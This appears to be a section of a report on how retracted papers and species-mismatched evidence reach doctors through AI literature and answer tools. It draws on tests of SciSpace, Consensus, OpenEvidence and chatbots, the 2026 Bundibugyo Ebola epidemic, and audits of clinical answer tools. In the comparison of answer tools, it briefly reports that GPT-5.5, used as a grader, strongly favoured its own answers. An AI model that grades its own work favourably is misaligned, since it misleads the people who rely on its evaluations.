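A second ivermectin preprint stayed online longer. Elgazzar and colleagues, in Egypt, posted a trial on the preprint server Research Square in November 2020 that seemed to show a fall in deaths of more than 90%. Jack Lawrence, a medical student, and others raised serious concerns about it, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021). Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, citing plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

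Eight days earlier, the journal *Open Forum Infectious Diseases* had published a meta-analysis that included the trial. It reported 56% fewer deaths with ivermectin (risk ratio 0.44). The authors retracted this version and submitted another without the Egyptian trial. The revised *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021) also excludes trials at high risk of bias from its main analysis, and finds no statistically significant reduction in deaths (risk ratio 0.90).

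Because the authors made both changes, the difference between 0.44 and 0.90 does not measure the effect of the one preprint. Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022), in *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, give figures that allow a cleaner calculation. The Egyptian trial had a risk ratio of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35), and the trials at low risk of bias had a combined risk ratio of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66). The table averages the log risk ratios and weights each by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error:

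SE = [ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)] / 3.92

| | Risk ratio | SE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elgazzar and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Low-risk trials | 0.96 | 0.28 | 87% |
| Combined | 0.70 | 0.26 | 100% |

Including the withdrawn trial changes the apparent reduction in deaths from 4% to 30%, even though the trial has only 13% of the weight. The combined result would still not be statistically significant, but a doctor with nothing better to offer might well act on it. Later trials make an effect that large unlikely. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 40 trials, estimated the risk ratio for deaths in hospital patients at 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20).

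News of the withdrawal was slow to reach even specialists. Cruciani explains in *Correction* that a team submitted another ivermectin review in August 2021 without knowing that Research Square had withdrawn the trial the month before. The reviewers had, however, rated the evidence as low or very low certainty. According to LSTM's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update*, Cochrane's reviewers were stricter in a later update, putting any trial with doubtful ethics approval or implausible results on hold until its authors could confirm its integrity.

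### Citations after a retraction

The Surgisphere retractions were front-page news, but many researchers went on using the papers. For *Many scientists citing two scandalous COVID-19 papers ignore their retractions*, published in *Science*, Piller (2021) examined 200 articles that cited the papers. More than half used them to support a scientific finding without mentioning the retraction. Some researchers had probably written their text before June 2020 and not checked it again.

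For example, *The recent outbreaks of human coronaviruses*, a review from August 2020, reports the Lancet study's finding of lower survival and calls the study a "recent clinical trial", although nobody had assigned the patients to treatments. A search tool that removes the Lancet paper from its results can still return the claim through the review, which its journal has no obvious reason to retract.

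### How much preprints change

Preprints have not been peer reviewed, which is an obvious reason to leave them out. To test how much difference review makes, *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared preprints with their journal versions up to the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract changed in some definite way for 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes did not alter the paper's overall message.

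This is reassuring about preprints that reach a journal, but the comparison had to leave out preprints that were never published in one, which probably include many of the worst. It also covered only papers that journals had accepted quickly. Peer review also does not reliably catch invented or unverifiable data. The Lancet study passed peer review, so a tool restricted to journals would have shown it to users in May 2020.

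Excluding preprints can also hide the best available evidence. The RECOVERY investigators posted their dexamethasone results as a preprint on 22 June 2020, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published them on 17 July. The table shows the share of patients who died within 28 days in each version.

| Patients at the start | Preprint: dexamethasone / usual care | Journal: dexamethasone / usual care |
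|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.0% / 40.7% | 29.3% / 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 21.5% / 25.0% | 23.3% / 26.2% |
| Receiving neither | 17.0% / 13.2% | 17.8% / 14.0% |

The conclusions did not change. Dexamethasone prevented about 12 deaths for every 100 patients on ventilators, according to the preprint's figures, so a 25-day delay could have led to many deaths. In practice, most doctors heard the main result from a press release on 16 June. But the preprint gave them the full data, including the finding that the drug did not benefit patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them.

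A sensible tool would include preprints, label them and replace them when a new version appears. Excluding all preprints would have blocked both the Egyptian ivermectin trial and the dexamethasone trial.

### Where a retraction notice gets lost

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a notice and marks the original on its website. The publisher can also report the retraction to Crossref, which registers digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that identify papers. Indexes and search services then look for the paper's DOI in their own records. EBSCO, which supplies databases to libraries, says it does this with data it updates daily and shows a warning in the list of results.

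Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page explains that publishers have never reported many of the retractions in the Retraction Watch database, which people compile from publishers' websites. Crossref acquired the database in September 2023 and made it public, but it is still incomplete, especially for corrections and expressions of concern. In MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the librarian Caitlin Bakker explains that publishers mark retractions in different ways. Many publish the notice as a separate article, so a search tool that does not link the two records can return the paper without the notice.

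A tool that saved a paper's PDF before the retraction will keep using the unmarked copy until someone replaces it, and authors may have left other copies on preprint servers and personal websites. The text under a DOI can also change. The PubMed record for the ivermectin meta-analysis has the original DOI and publication date, 6 July 2021, but shows the revised abstract. A tool that saved the abstract in July 2021 could report a large benefit, while a reader who followed its link would find no significant effect.

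A search tool may correctly flag a paper as retracted but omit the warning from its written answer. In 2025, Tay tested several answer tools on two retracted papers, one famous and one obscure, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Scite's ordinary search labelled the famous paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the paper with no warning. Ai2 Scholar QA described the famous retraction but missed the obscure one, perhaps because it picked up the warning from other papers that discussed the case. If so, it would do badly in the first weeks after a retraction, before other papers have discussed it.

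Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both summarised the paper without a warning. A doctor who downloads a retracted article and asks a chatbot for the main points could therefore miss the retraction.

Finally, a language model may have learned the paper's claims in training. Thelwall (2025) points out in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* that a model can be trained on both a paper and its retraction notice and still repeat the finding without mentioning the notice. If the journal retracts the paper after the training data ends, the data won't include the notice, so the model has to look up the paper's status each time it uses the paper.

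### Tests of search tools and chatbots

In a small test, librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer hospital in New York, searched three AI research assistants for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. PubMed and the publisher both displayed prominent warnings. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes the results.

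SciSpace returned the paper without a warning and offered what seemed to be the old PDF. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the journal had retracted the paper, it answered that the paper did not discuss this. It also failed to find the separate retraction note. Consensus gave no warning either, but linked to the publisher's page, where a reader would see one. Elicit's summary had no warning, although its full text and PDF were clearly marked. A reader who stopped at the summary would have missed the retraction in all three tools, though a test of one paper cannot show how often they fail.

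*MIT Technology Review* used a larger sample in June 2025. It asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed comparison in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested free versions of nine tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. The ten included the small French study that started the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine in March 2020, which its journal did not retract until December 2024. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

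| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overview or list without warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

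The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on fixed databases, while general chatbots draw on a wider range of sources. Tay's results are consistent with this, since the OpenAI and Google systems that searched the open web found a Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. The team also tested OpenEvidence, an answer tool for health professionals, on the papers within its field. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

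The middle column is the most relevant to an ordinary search, because a doctor who knew enough to ask about a retraction would already be suspicious. That column may make the tools look more careful than they are, because a tool got credit for leaving out the retracted paper for any reason, including failing to find it. With 15 papers, differences of two or three between tools may be due to chance.

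Chatbots warned users about retractions fairly often in a test by Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. For each of 93 retracted stem cell papers, the researchers asked which study had reached its conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in just under two-thirds of those. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so a low count of retracted citations does not make a tool safe. Because the researchers were effectively asking for the retracted papers, these rates are weak evidence of how often one would appear in an ordinary search.

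Unless prompted or able to check online, models rarely mention retractions. Thelwall's 2025 study had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the known concerns about the article, and *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, in The Scientist, reports that most of the scores were high. In the 2026 test, three offline models recognised at most 18% of retracted articles, even though Thelwall had chosen famous cases to give them the best chance. The models seldom labelled a sound article as retracted, but when they did, they sometimes invented a detailed retraction notice.

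Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with a record number of retractions, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. Boldt's reputation may have influenced their answers. When the team repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to vague warnings such as "worth double-checking".

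These tests use different questions and count different mistakes, so it isn't possible to combine them into one error rate. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a common score for an answer:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If an answer cites no papers to support a claim, it scores 1. An answer that cites ten ivermectin trials, including the withdrawn Egyptian trial, scores 0.9, even though that one trial could account for most of the apparent benefit. The score would be more useful to a doctor if it also reflected whether the conclusion holds without the retracted paper.

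### What vendors have changed

Consensus cited 18 of the 21 retracted papers in the June 2025 test, and 5 when *MIT Technology Review* repeated the test in August 2025. The company told the magazine that it had lacked good retraction data, and that it now combined data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. Elicit removes papers that OpenAlex, a public index of research, marks as retracted, and was working on adding other sources. The Allen Institute for AI said that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.

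Other products, including Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant, leave retracted papers out of AI answers, according to Tay. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, also shows the reasons for retractions in its ordinary search, using data from Retraction Watch. Excluding retracted papers is a good default for a doctor choosing a treatment, but a researcher studying how a false claim spread needs to see the paper with a warning.

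Indirect use of retracted work is harder to catch. MSK Library's *LibKey Now Flags Both First and Second Order Retractions* explains that since summer 2025, the library tool LibKey has also flagged papers that cite retracted ones. Such flags could have alerted readers to the reviews that relied on Surgisphere. Many will be false alarms, because a paper may cite a retracted study only to criticise it.

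The newest models in these tests, GPT-5 and GPT OSS 120B, date from August 2025, and current systems that routinely search the web may do better. But even a perfect check of retraction records can't flag a paper until the journal has acted. On 30 May 2020, such a check would not have flagged the Lancet paper, although 120 researchers had publicly questioned its data two days earlier. To warn a doctor that day, a tool would have had to find the researchers' letter and connect it to the paper.

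## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic as a test case

Sound papers can also mislead a doctor if they are about a different virus. This risk is high in the 2026 Ebola epidemic because the Bundibugyo virus is causing it, while most research on Ebola vaccines and treatments is about the related Zaire virus.

The epidemic is useful for studying how exposed readers are to misleading retrieval, but it is not evidence that a tool has harmed anyone. Two searches of PubMed and one of arXiv in late 2026 found no study of clinicians or responders using AI literature tools during the epidemic. Press reports may describe such use, in this epidemic or in that year's hantavirus outbreak. The closest research evaluates the tools themselves. Perri and colleagues presented EpiLens in October 2026 as preparation for future outbreaks and checked its labels against 214 hand-labelled papers. AgentSLR's test included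 Ebola papers, but it also measured the software rather than how responders used it.

### The epidemic up to December 2026

On 5 May 2026, the WHO received an alert about a deadly illness in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first laboratory tests were negative because they used a cartridge designed for the Zaire virus. On 15 May, the national laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight of 13 blood samples, and the government declared an outbreak. The editorial *Closing Critical Gaps in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola Response* attributes a delay of weeks to the negative results. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, according to its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

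Kopp (2026), in *Bundibugyo Virus Disease*, concludes that doctors who still suspect Ebola disease after a negative Zaire test should test more broadly. The same mismatch between virus species is harder to notice in a literature search, because the search returns a page of good papers instead of a negative result.

By 2 December, the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up only 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported in late August that Uganda, where the virus had spread in May, had controlled its outbreak and found no new cases after 16 July. Kenya and Nigeria later confirmed cases, but by mid-November both were counting down to the end of their outbreaks. WHO kept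 the emergency in force on 18 November and a week later updated its recommendations, which it summarises as a call for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026).

### A small literature inside a larger one

A doctor who looks up Bundibugyo virus will find few papers about it and thousands about its relatives, whereas in 2020 doctors had too many papers about COVID-19. Bundibugyo virus had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, in Uganda in 2007–2008 and in the DRC in 2012, and experiments with the live virus require the most secure type of laboratory.

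*Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (Boatemaa, Osei and Forkuo, 2026) screened 4,379 records on ebolaviruses and selected 100 studies, of which only 23 were specifically about Bundibugyo virus. Five of the 100 were clinical trials and one was a systematic review. The paper does not classify 87 by study design. It describes these in one place as news, commentary and reviews, and in another as reviews, news or laboratory studies, although its criteria excluded opinion pieces, letters and editorials.

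Tools that favour highly cited papers would make Bundibugyo research even harder to find. In the review's citation data, papers on vaccination had a median of 27 citations, while the three papers on Bundibugyo had a median of 7. The comparison is rough with so few papers, but research on a rare virus will usually collect fewer citations than research on a common one.

### How the review searched and screened

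A Python script ran 24 PubMed queries and sent 55 keyword strings to the indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and the authors searched further sources by hand. Two people then screened the titles and abstracts independently, and a third settled disagreements. The methods section mentions no classifier or language model.

A formula also helped to decide which papers reached the final 100. Boatemaa and colleagues gave each paper a relevance score with these weights:

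score = 0.40 × query match + 0.30 × recency + 0.15 × citations + 0.15 × rigour

This ranking formula includes study quality, which most search engines' formulas leave out, but gives it half the weight of recency. If both papers matched the queries equally well, a 2026 commentary with no citations and no rigour would score the same as a 2012 field study with full marks for citations and rigour.

Favouring new papers is reasonable in most emergencies, but much of the direct evidence from patients here came from the outbreaks of 2007–2008 and 2012, and the paper defined recent work as that from 2023 to 2026. Even so, 41 of the 100 studies date from before 2020. The paper acknowledges that other weights might have produced a different top 100.

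The review also contains errors that a tool could repeat. It gives the fatality rate in the 2012 outbreak as about 51%, based on 13 deaths among 38 confirmed cases, but those figures give a rate of 34%. It dates the international emergency to 5 May in one passage and 17 May in another. The stated search date is 1 May, before the WHO had heard of the outbreak, yet the review cites papers about it. A ranking based on study type would probably still place the review near the top because its title includes the term "systematic scoping review".

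### A search for "Ebola vaccine efficacy"

Suppose a doctor in Ituri typed "Ebola vaccine efficacy" into an answer tool in June 2026. No efficacy trial against Bundibugyo virus had begun, so the correct answer was that nobody knew whether any vaccine would protect people against it. The tool's search would still return the closest matches.

The closest matches would probably be trials of Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against the Zaire virus, because their reports contain all three of the doctor's words. The virus names make the mistake easier, because specialists now use "Ebola virus" for the Zaire virus alone and "Ebola disease" for the illnesses caused by the whole group. A paper about the Zaire virus can therefore use "Ebola" throughout, while one about the Bundibugyo virus has to include "Bundibugyo". Embedding similarity may not separate them either, since two vaccine studies can have nearly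 identical text except for the virus's name.

Ranking by study type could make the result worse. In June, the direct evidence on Bundibugyo vaccines came from animals, while the Zaire evidence included human trials. A multiplier of 1.7 for randomised trials, which corrected the order of a case series and a trial in the earlier example, would here rank a Zaire trial above a Bundibugyo monkey study that had scored up to 70% higher.

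The tool's language model might then write that the Ebola vaccine is highly effective and cite several well-conducted trials. The doctor could open each citation and find that it supported the sentence. A caption in *Ebola vaccine induces T cell cross-reactivity against Bundibugyo virus in humans* (2026), a news release from the German science service idw, calls Ervebo "a highly efficacious vaccine against Ebola virus". This is correct in the specialists' sense, but a doctor treating patients in what people call an Ebola epidemic could easily misread it. A clinic that made this mistake might vaccinate its staff and then relax other precautions.

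Adding "Bundibugyo" to the query would help, but it would also bring up contradictory statements. Boatemaa and colleagues write in their introduction that the surface proteins of the Zaire and Bundibugyo viruses differ too much for Ervebo to provide cross-protection. Later, they describe an experiment in which 75% of monkeys given a single dose of a Zaire vaccine of the same type as Ervebo survived infection with Bundibugyo virus. A tool that quotes the best-matching passage could return either statement.

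Headlines can also overstate the evidence. GMJ News titled an article *Zaire Ebola vaccine shows partial cross-protection against Bundibugyo strain in ongoing outbreak* (2026), but its summary says only that the vaccine "may provide" such protection. According to idw, immune cells from vaccinated people reacted to Bundibugyo virus. This is a reason to test the vaccine, but it does not show that the vaccine prevents the disease.

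### Treatments tested against the wrong virus

Evidence on treatments has the same problem. Inmazeb, a mixture of three antibodies, is approved for the Zaire virus, and a clinical trial called PALM supports that use. According to Kopp, the only direct evidence for it against Bundibugyo virus is that one of the three antibodies blocked the virus in the laboratory. That antibody blocked Sudan virus, a related virus, even more strongly, but gave monkeys little or no protection against it in preliminary tests.

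The antiviral drug remdesivir has more promising laboratory results. In cell cultures, 110 nanomolar was enough to reduce Bundibugyo virus by 90%, compared with 284 nanomolar for Zaire virus. A reader could conclude from these figures that the drug works better against Bundibugyo virus, but Kopp found no animal or clinical results showing a benefit against that virus. Only the Zaire evidence includes successful treatment of monkeys.

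Even direct evidence can mislead in a short summary. Kopp describes two antibody treatments tested in monkeys infected with Bundibugyo virus:

| Treatment | Treated monkeys that survived | Untreated monkeys that survived |
|---|---|---|
| BDBV289-N | 6 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| MBP134AF | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

If a tool reported only how many treated monkeys survived, BDBV289-N would look better than MBP134AF. But 12 of the 16 monkeys in the BDBV289-N experiment survived, including all six that were treated. If the treatment had no effect, there would still have been a 12% chance that all six were among the survivors. The corresponding figure for MBP134AF is about 5%. Kopp considers MBP134AF the strongest antibody candidate, though neither result shows that a treatment works in people.

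Excluding every paper about the Zaire virus would remove research that can suggest which treatments to test, including some experiments on both viruses. It would be safer to label each result with the virus studied and whether the evidence came from patients, animals or cells. EpiLens could probably add these labels quickly, because its users define categories in ordinary language and do not need to train it on new examples. Somebody would still have to check the labels, especially for papers that discuss several viruses.

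### How quickly a correct answer expires

The advice on Ervebo changed within months:

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| 28 May | The WHO advises against using Ervebo outside research, because the evidence of cross-protection is very limited |
| 31 July | WHO advisers review new animal data and recommend a Phase 3 study of Ervebo |
| October | The Tumaini trial begins testing Ervebo in the DRC |
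| 4 November | The WHO announces that its expert groups recommend adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo virus |
| 30 November | The first volunteers in the trial receive one of them, ChAdOx1 BDBV |

The first entry comes from WHO's emergency guidance (2026) and the second from the advisers' meeting report published by WHO (2026). The November announcement comes from allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026), a copy of a WHO release. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) gives the trial dates. According to CEPI, which funds vaccine development, no vaccine against Bundibugyo virus had been approved as of 30 November.

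The July recommendation was consistent with the May guidance because both limited Ervebo to research. But a tool that relied on the May document in November would have missed the trial, and a doctor using that tool might not have told a patient's contacts that they could ask to join.

Case counts went out of date even faster. The table gives confirmed totals for the DRC alone. The figures for 14 May and 14 July come from Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*. Those for 2 June, 24 June and 9 August come from *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* and *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*. The remaining figures are from WHO bulletins of August, November and December.

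| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Deaths as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 June | 363 | 62 | 17% |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 25% |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 38% |
| 9 August | 4,381 | 2,011 | 46% |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 48% |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 49% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49% |

On 9 August, a tool with an index only 26 days out of date would have given less than half the current number of cases. Case totals also depend on the area covered. Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, report 378 cases on 2 June, including 15 in Uganda. A tool that compared this total with a later figure for the DRC alone would slightly understate the growth.

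The share of patients who died is a more dangerous figure to take from an early report. It was about one in six in the count for 2 June and one in two in the December count. This rise doesn't necessarily mean the virus became deadlier, because many of the patients counted in June had only recently fallen ill, and some of them would die later. Mwenebitu and colleagues warn about this delay, missed cases and later corrections to the data. In June, the WHO's range of 30% to 50% for earlier outbreaks was a better guide to the risk than the latest count, so a tool that prioritized the newest source would have given the worse answer.

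Forecasts also became outdated quickly. Mwenebitu and colleagues used data up to 14 July to project between 2,435 and 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027, and called their scenarios highly uncertain. The highest scenario assumed about 48 new cases a day, but the actual average from 14 July to 26 August was 87. The case total had passed the lowest projection by 9 August and the highest by 17 November.

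The paper with these forecasts appeared on 6 October, when its data were 84 days old. A tool that sorted by publication date would have ranked it as newer than the WHO's August bulletin, which listed almost three times as many cases. To avoid this, the tool would need to extract the date of the data from the text and show it beside the number.

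## Audits of the AI answer tools doctors use

By late 2026, many doctors were asking their questions of an AI answer tool instead of a search engine. The best known in the United States is OpenEvidence, from a company founded in 2022. It searches medical journals and guidelines and writes an answer with citations. Researchers have compared its answers with those of general chatbots, checked its references and looked for dangerous mistakes. Some of their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

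### How many doctors use answer tools

Most usage figures come from OpenEvidence itself. Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, that nearly two-thirds of US doctors use the tool and that it received more than 42 million questions in a month. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* cites an earlier company figure that over 40% of US doctors, or about 400,000, consulted the tool daily. The numbers are at least compatible, since 42 million questions a month from 400,000 doctors would be three or four questions per doctor per day.

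*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that more than 80% of doctors use AI tools in their practice. That figure includes tools that do not search the literature.

In NOHARM, a randomised study by a research network led by doctors from Stanford and Harvard, some of the 101 US doctors answered test cases and could consult anything they liked. According to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026), they used its tool in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI chatbots combined in 19.8%. They therefore consulted no external chatbot in at least 57.9% of responses. Doctors may behave differently with real patients, but the result suggests that regular users of these tools still answer many questions without them.

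These figures are for the United States. They are a poor guide to what doctors elsewhere would use in an epidemic, because OpenEvidence has withdrawn from the European Union and the United Kingdom.

### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

On 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published in *Nature Medicine* a comparison of five AI systems. Three were the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The other two were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an answer tool from the publisher of a reference work that doctors have used for decades. The general models did better on all three sets of questions.

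Two of the sets were public benchmarks. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, and OpenAI's HealthBench scores written answers against a list of criteria. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have been trained on the benchmark questions and answers. In the published study, a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 benchmark questions and older general models.

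The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Twelve doctors rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer. The general models again scored highest, and the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

Both companies criticised the study. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing the problem with the benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann told Spichak the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study, since the team had published its scoring criteria and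 some sample questions but not the full set. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed nevertheless found the doctors' ratings the most convincing part. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that such ratings favour general models because those models write more fluently.

The study's main lesson for literature triage is that searching medical sources does not guarantee a better answer. It provides little information about the searches themselves, because none of the four ratings concerned the references. An answer could earn full marks with weak or wrong citations. A good rating also can't show whether an answer came from papers the tool found or from its model's training. That matters little for a question about high blood pressure, which either source could answer, but it matters a good deal when a disease is too new to be in the training data.

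### A comparison with the opposite result

Later the same month, OpenEvidence came first in a larger test. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. They used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Then 149 US doctors, each working in their own specialty, compared pairs of answers without knowing which systems had written them.

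The main measure was the win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's lead is clear but smaller than it may look, because many comparisons were ties. Doctors rated its answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of their comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and no different in the remaining 40% or so. Answer length also mattered. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

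OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of sources. However, the doctors in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. They were probably responding to phrases such as "guidelines recommend", which make an answer sound well supported. A smaller group did see citations and gave broadly similar ratings. But the median comparison took 127 seconds, including reading two answers and rating them on five criteria, so few doctors can have opened the references.

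Feng and colleagues had no affiliation with OpenEvidence and analysed the data without knowing which system was which, but the company ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, but the tool also came first among those without accounts, by a smaller margin.

Where the questions came from may explain part of the conflict with the *Nature Medicine* study, because each kind of tool did best on questions from its own users. That study's real queries came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. But the two teams also got different winners on HealthBench, so the source of the questions cannot be the whole explanation. AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the *Nature Medicine* study, while doctors compared them in the study by Feng and colleagues. When Feng and colleagues had AI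 models repeat the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, so AI grading is weak evidence for comparing AI systems.

### Errors in the Wisconsin pharmacy study

Average ratings can hide rare but dangerous answers. Pharmacists and a librarian at the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked for such answers by asking OpenEvidence questions about drug treatment and comparing its responses with the evidence. The *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* had published their paper by mid-June 2026, and the university publicised it in September.

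UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of the mistakes. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of Wisconsin health librarians, singles out such faulty summaries as a problem that earlier studies of AI tools largely overlooked.

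A doctor who doubts a dose can check the drug's label in a minute. Misapplied research is harder to catch because the link leads to a real paper on a closely related subject, and the doctor has to read it to see that it concerns different patients or a different situation. An answer about Bundibugyo virus that relies on a Zaire virus trial would misapply research in this way.

The examples show that these errors happen, but not how often. If one OpenEvidence answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous dose, 42 million questions a month would produce 4,200 such answers. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, a tester would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous dose. The company also updates the tool continuously, so it may have since corrected the errors from Wisconsin or introduced others. Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by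 its date.

Doctors rely on these tools for doses. Adam Rodman, the other outside expert Spichak asked about the *Nature Medicine* study, uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups "like a drug dose" and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. General models are not obviously safer for doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, an OpenEvidence competitor, in which popular general models made dangerous dosing errors and Doximity's own checking tool did better. Doximity has a commercial interest in that result, but the Wisconsin example makes the result plausible.

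### Invented citations

A citation in an AI tool's answer can mislead a doctor in four ways. The paper may not exist, it may not support the sentence, it may support the sentence but be weak evidence, or it may be sound but a better paper is missing. Invented papers have received the most attention, but they are now the smallest of the four problems in tools that search before they write.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed none as invented, but three abstracts had attribution errors. The *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* review covered 11 studies published between 2024 and 2026, which also found that the tool avoided invented references.

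General models with web search now rarely invent papers either, but they often attach the wrong identifier to a reference. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 reviews on heart disease and checked the 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the problems were pure inventions, or fewer than 2 in every 1,000 references. In 77% of the problems, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article.

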